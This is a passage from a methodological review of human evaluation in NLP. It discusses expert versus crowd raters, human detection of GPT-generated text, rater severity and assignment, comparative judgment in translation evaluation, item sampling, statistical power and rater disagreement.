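| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

When crowd workers rated the stories side by side, they found about two thirds of the gap that teachers found on the last three criteria. Expertise therefore explains only part of the teachers' advantage over the crowd's separate ratings. The same three teachers rated both sets of stories, but different workers gave the separate ratings for each set, so any difference in generosity between the groups of workers affected the comparison.

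Careless reading was another problem. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between a worker's submissions and removed everyone whose median was under 40 seconds, which eliminated 42% of ratings on average. Removing these workers raised the human stories' coherence score on the second day from 3.92 to 4.33. The teachers took about 70 seconds per human story and 87 per GPT-2 story. The GPT-2 stories took longer because the teachers kept trying to work out what the author had meant.

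Hiring experts did not cost much more. Three ratings each for 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the teachers and $262.50 with teachers hired through a freelance site. The freelance teachers also preferred the human-written stories. Expertise matters more for some criteria than others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a study of summaries in which crowd workers struggled to judge usefulness and repetition but could judge other criteria.

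### What a few minutes of training can do

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers to read five texts each and guess whether a person or a language model had written them. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than chance.

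The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers, using the GPT-3 texts:

- Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%.
- Three practice texts with the answers explained raised it to 55%.
- Three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text, raised it to 53%.

Only the practice texts made a significant difference overall, but they made no significant difference within any single type of text. Agreement between workers stayed close to zero.

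Accuracy near 50% could mean that the raters were poor or that the human and machine texts were too similar in quality for anyone to tell apart, so the workers' explanations are better evidence of how well they judged. Without training, 47% of their points were about form, such as spelling or style, and 25% were about content. They also cited the same features, such as formality or grammatical errors, as signs of both human and machine writing. After training with practice texts, the share about content rose to 50%. Training changed what workers paid attention to far more than it changed their accuracy.

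These results apply only to guessing a text's author after very brief training. Clark and colleagues suggest that longer training might work better. The teachers in the story study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but many of the crowd workers rated only one or two.

### Which rater judges which system

Differences in severity can be large even among trained professionals. In the Chinese–English ratings by Freitag and colleagues, the most lenient of the six raters gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the harshest gave 6.27. All eight machine systems fell between 5.03 and 5.85. (The raters judged partly different documents, which may explain some of the difference.)

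Suppose these two raters score two equally good systems, but the harsh rater judges 60% of the first system's outputs and 40% of the second's. The first system averages 0.6 × 6.27 + 0.4 × 3.50 = 5.16 and the second 4.61. This accidental gap of 0.55 is two thirds of the gap between the best and worst machine systems in the study. It disappears if each rater judges both systems on the same documents, as the raters did in that study.

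Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much such decisions matter. They collected nearly 140,000 MQM ratings of segments from 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three professionals rating every output. They then simulated many small studies by sampling from these ratings and checked how often one study confirmed another.

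Their measure is strict because it requires the second study to reproduce the order of every pair that differed significantly in the first. If the first study found 20 significant differences, each with an independent 98% chance of holding up, the second would confirm all of them only 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20).

Giving all the outputs for a document to the same rater roughly doubled this measure for English–German compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater an equal number of outputs from every system, but from different documents, helped less. Converting ratings to z-scores helped most when the assignment was poor and only modestly when it was good.

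Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for English–German, but letting a few raters do most of it was better for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese raters disagreed a good deal about individual documents but largely agreed on the overall ranking. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement about individual documents.

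A stable ranking can still be wrong: if every rater prefers literal translations, repeated studies will produce the same biased ranking. The simulated studies also drew on the same six or seven people, so they do not show what would happen with new raters. *STABLEVAL* (2026) similarly defines stability as the correlation between rankings based on different subsets of raters, and it estimates each rater's reliability when calculating scores.

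### One output at a time or two side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three tasks. Professional translators marked MQM errors in one translation at a time, marked them in two translations side by side, or said which of two translations was better and whether it was much better. The same three translators judged a given document in all three tasks. The study covered five pairs of similar systems in each of two language pairs.

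| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The largest effect was on consistency. When two translations contained the same error, a rater working on one translation at a time often marked it in only one of them. Raters marked the same words in both translations 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them together for Chinese–English, and 45% and 79% for English–German. Marking a shared error in only one translation makes two equal translations look different, which may explain why raters produced fewer ties when they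 saw translations separately.

All three tasks gave the same winner in nine of the ten system pairs. In the tenth, the simple choice gave a different winner, but the margin was not significant.

The simple choice separated the most pairs in Song and colleagues' significance tests, even though they suggest it is too coarse to detect small differences. They estimate that it costs about a third less than MQM, but it does not show what is wrong with a translation.

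The raters did the ordinary MQM task in 2023 and the other two in 2024, so some of the improvement may come from another year of practice. The extra practice could also help explain why consistency rose, though less, between systems that raters had not seen together. The gains in agreement are modest except for side-by-side MQM in English–German. This pattern is consistent with the mixed record of comparative judgments in the ReproNLP repeats.

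### Which items people judge

Even perfect raters can give a misleading ranking if the items they rate are an unlucky sample. Suppose system A beats system B by one point on six of ten documents and loses by one point on the other four. A is better overall, but a random sample of three documents puts B ahead a third of the time.

*Better than Random* (2024) examined 1,404 papers from the previous two years. In 270 of them, people judged only part of the test set. Researchers reported drawing the items at random in 60.7% of these 270 papers, and did not say how they chose them in the other 39.3% (about 106 papers). Readers of the second group cannot rule out that the researchers picked items that suited their system. Even researchers who select at random can bias the result by drawing again if they dislike it. If two systems are equally good, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five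 draws favours the researchers' own.

To see how much the selection matters, the researchers took 16 existing datasets with human ratings, covering 137 systems and 44 quality criteria. They drew five random subsets from each dataset and ranked the systems on each subset. In 14 of the 16 datasets, the rankings were not all the same.

That count includes trivial swaps between neighbouring systems, but some changes were large. The researchers compared each subset's ranking with the full ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. For the accuracy of one set of summaries, three random draws gave values of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.00, where 0.00 means that only half of the pairs were in the same order as in the full ranking.

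Their alternative is to choose items in several rounds:

1. An automatic metric scores every item, and the program picks a small first batch spread evenly from the lowest scores to the highest.
2. People judge that batch.
3. The program learns to predict the human scores from eight automatic metrics and ranks the remaining items by predicted quality.
4. It divides them into groups of similar quality and takes one item from each, avoiding texts that closely resemble those already chosen.
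5. People judge the new batch, and the program repeats the last two steps.

This method gave an average tau of 0.83 and found the best system on 41 of the 44 criteria. The benefit varied a great deal. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, the method scored 0.95 for coherence, where three random draws averaged 0.61, but its score of 0.33 for fluency was below the random average of 0.42.

The standard in this test was the ranking that the same ratings gave on the full dataset, so the method can correct an unlucky choice of items but not an unlucky choice of raters.

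### How many raters and items are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when one exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people has more than 80% power to detect this preference, and a study of 25 has about 30%.

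In the small study, at least 18 of the 25 people must choose the same system for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is 72%, so every significant result in favour of the better system exaggerates its true lead. If researchers publish only significant results, the literature will overstate how much new systems improve on old ones.

Card and colleagues then examined 117 human evaluations from 41 EMNLP 2019 papers, each comparing a new system with its best rival. All used rating scales. In 69% of the experiments, people judged 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. To estimate the statistical power of such designs, they measured how much raters and items varied in several large datasets and simulated thousands of evaluations.

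With the variation typical of most of these datasets, a study with three raters and 100 items had too little power unless the true difference was at least a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. When ratings varied less, detecting a difference of 0.2 points with 100 items took at least ten raters. These are estimates for typical designs, since few papers published the data needed to calculate their power. The recent papers that Mei and colleagues audited still did not include power analyses.

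#### Why more items cannot replace more raters

Suppose k raters each judge the same n items from two systems. The variance of the measured difference between the systems is approximately

variance = rater variance / k + item variance / n + residual variance / (kn).

The first term reflects how much raters differ in the gap they see between the two systems. A rater's general harshness cancels out because each rater judges both systems. The second term reflects how much the gap varies from item to item, and the third covers everything else, including lapses of attention. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

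The figures below are based on invented standard deviations of 0.3 for raters, 0.8 for items and 1.0 for the residual, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Raters | Items | Judgments per system | Rater term | Item term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.0300 | 0.0064 | 0.0033 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0300 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 | 0.0008 | 0.12 |

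Rating ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, because the rater term does not change. With three raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.17, however many items they rate. Using four times as many raters reduces it to 0.12 with less than half the work of the second design. To be detected with 80% power, a true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.56 points in the first design and 0.34 in the third.

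A common mistake that can hide this problem is to treat items as the only source of chance in the significance test. This leaves out the rater term, so the standard error for three raters and 1,000 items appears to be 0.03 instead of 0.18. A difference of 0.1 points would look highly significant, although three other raters could easily reverse it. Card and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which account for variation in both raters and items.

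Small groups of raters are common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a survey in which 39% of papers used one to five raters. In the ReproNLP repeats, rankings were more reproducible in experiments with at least seven raters.

#### One rating per item or several

Card and colleagues advise using more raters per item, while Riley and colleagues found that one rating per item gives more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. This advice conflicts less than it seems to, because the simulations by Riley and colleagues used the whole pool of raters either way, so a second rating per item added no new people. In a typical small study, the same few raters judge everything, so each extra rating per item requires another rater.

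The formula shows that the number of raters matters most. If 12 raters split 300 items, with one rating per item, the standard error is about 0.11. This is slightly lower than in the table's third design, which needs four times as many judgments, and far lower than in the first design, which needs the same 300 judgments per system. With only one rating per item, researchers cannot measure how far the raters agree, so they could also have everyone judge a small shared set.

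The number of items needed also depends on how close the systems are. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reaching an average tau of 0.9 with their full results would take 951 single MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. The Chinese–English figure is nearly twice the number of segments in that test set. They also found that a fixed budget goes further with three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than with longer passages from a few.

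### What a missing description hides

When a paper leaves out details such as the number of raters, readers can't estimate how noisy its ratings are. Suppose a paper reports only that 100 items received three ratings each. The standard error in the example above is 0.20 if the same three people judged every item, but 0.11 if 60 crowd workers judged five items each. A difference of 0.3 points would be convincing only in the second case, and readers couldn't tell which case applied. Card and colleagues could not find the total number of raters for 28% of the experiments they examined, or the number of ratings per item for 34%.

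Publishing the anonymous raw ratings, with a code for each rater and item, would let readers calculate the noise. To detect a systematic shift, readers also need to know who the raters were, what instructions they had and whether they saw the source text.

Experiments in this area show that untrained raters, uneven assignment and small samples can distort a result, but they do not compare ad-hoc protocols with standard ones as such. An ad-hoc protocol with twelve careful raters could easily be less noisy than a standard one with three. Adopting a standard protocol reduces noise only if it leads to better raters, instructions or assignment.

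### Disagreement that is not an error

Disagreement between raters may reflect different tastes rather than noise. One reader can enjoy a story that another finds dull without either being wrong. In the study by Karpinska and colleagues, even the teachers agreed on likability no more than expected by chance. They also disagreed about whether to lower a story's grammar score for slang that suited the prompt. Dhar and colleagues list genuine ambiguity among the long-standing problems with treating human labels as the truth, and cite research that builds disagreement into the evaluation.

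Raters disagree because of mistakes as well as differences in taste. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 cases on which they had differed most, leaving out likability. When they rated the stories again, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases because of a simple lapse. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from how strict each teacher was. WMT's judges also often contradicted themselves when they saw the same translations twice. Having raters repeat some items helps separate the two causes with little extra work, because raters should repeat an answer that reflects a stable preference but often won't repeat a careless one.

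Where tastes differ, researchers need more raters, because three readers are too few to represent the public. The rater term in the formula above includes real differences in taste, so training people until they agree would lower that term but could also remove the information the study was meant to collect. Averaging can also hide these differences, since a story that every reader rates 3 has the same mean as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5. For criteria such as likability, papers should therefore report the spread of ratings alongside the mean.
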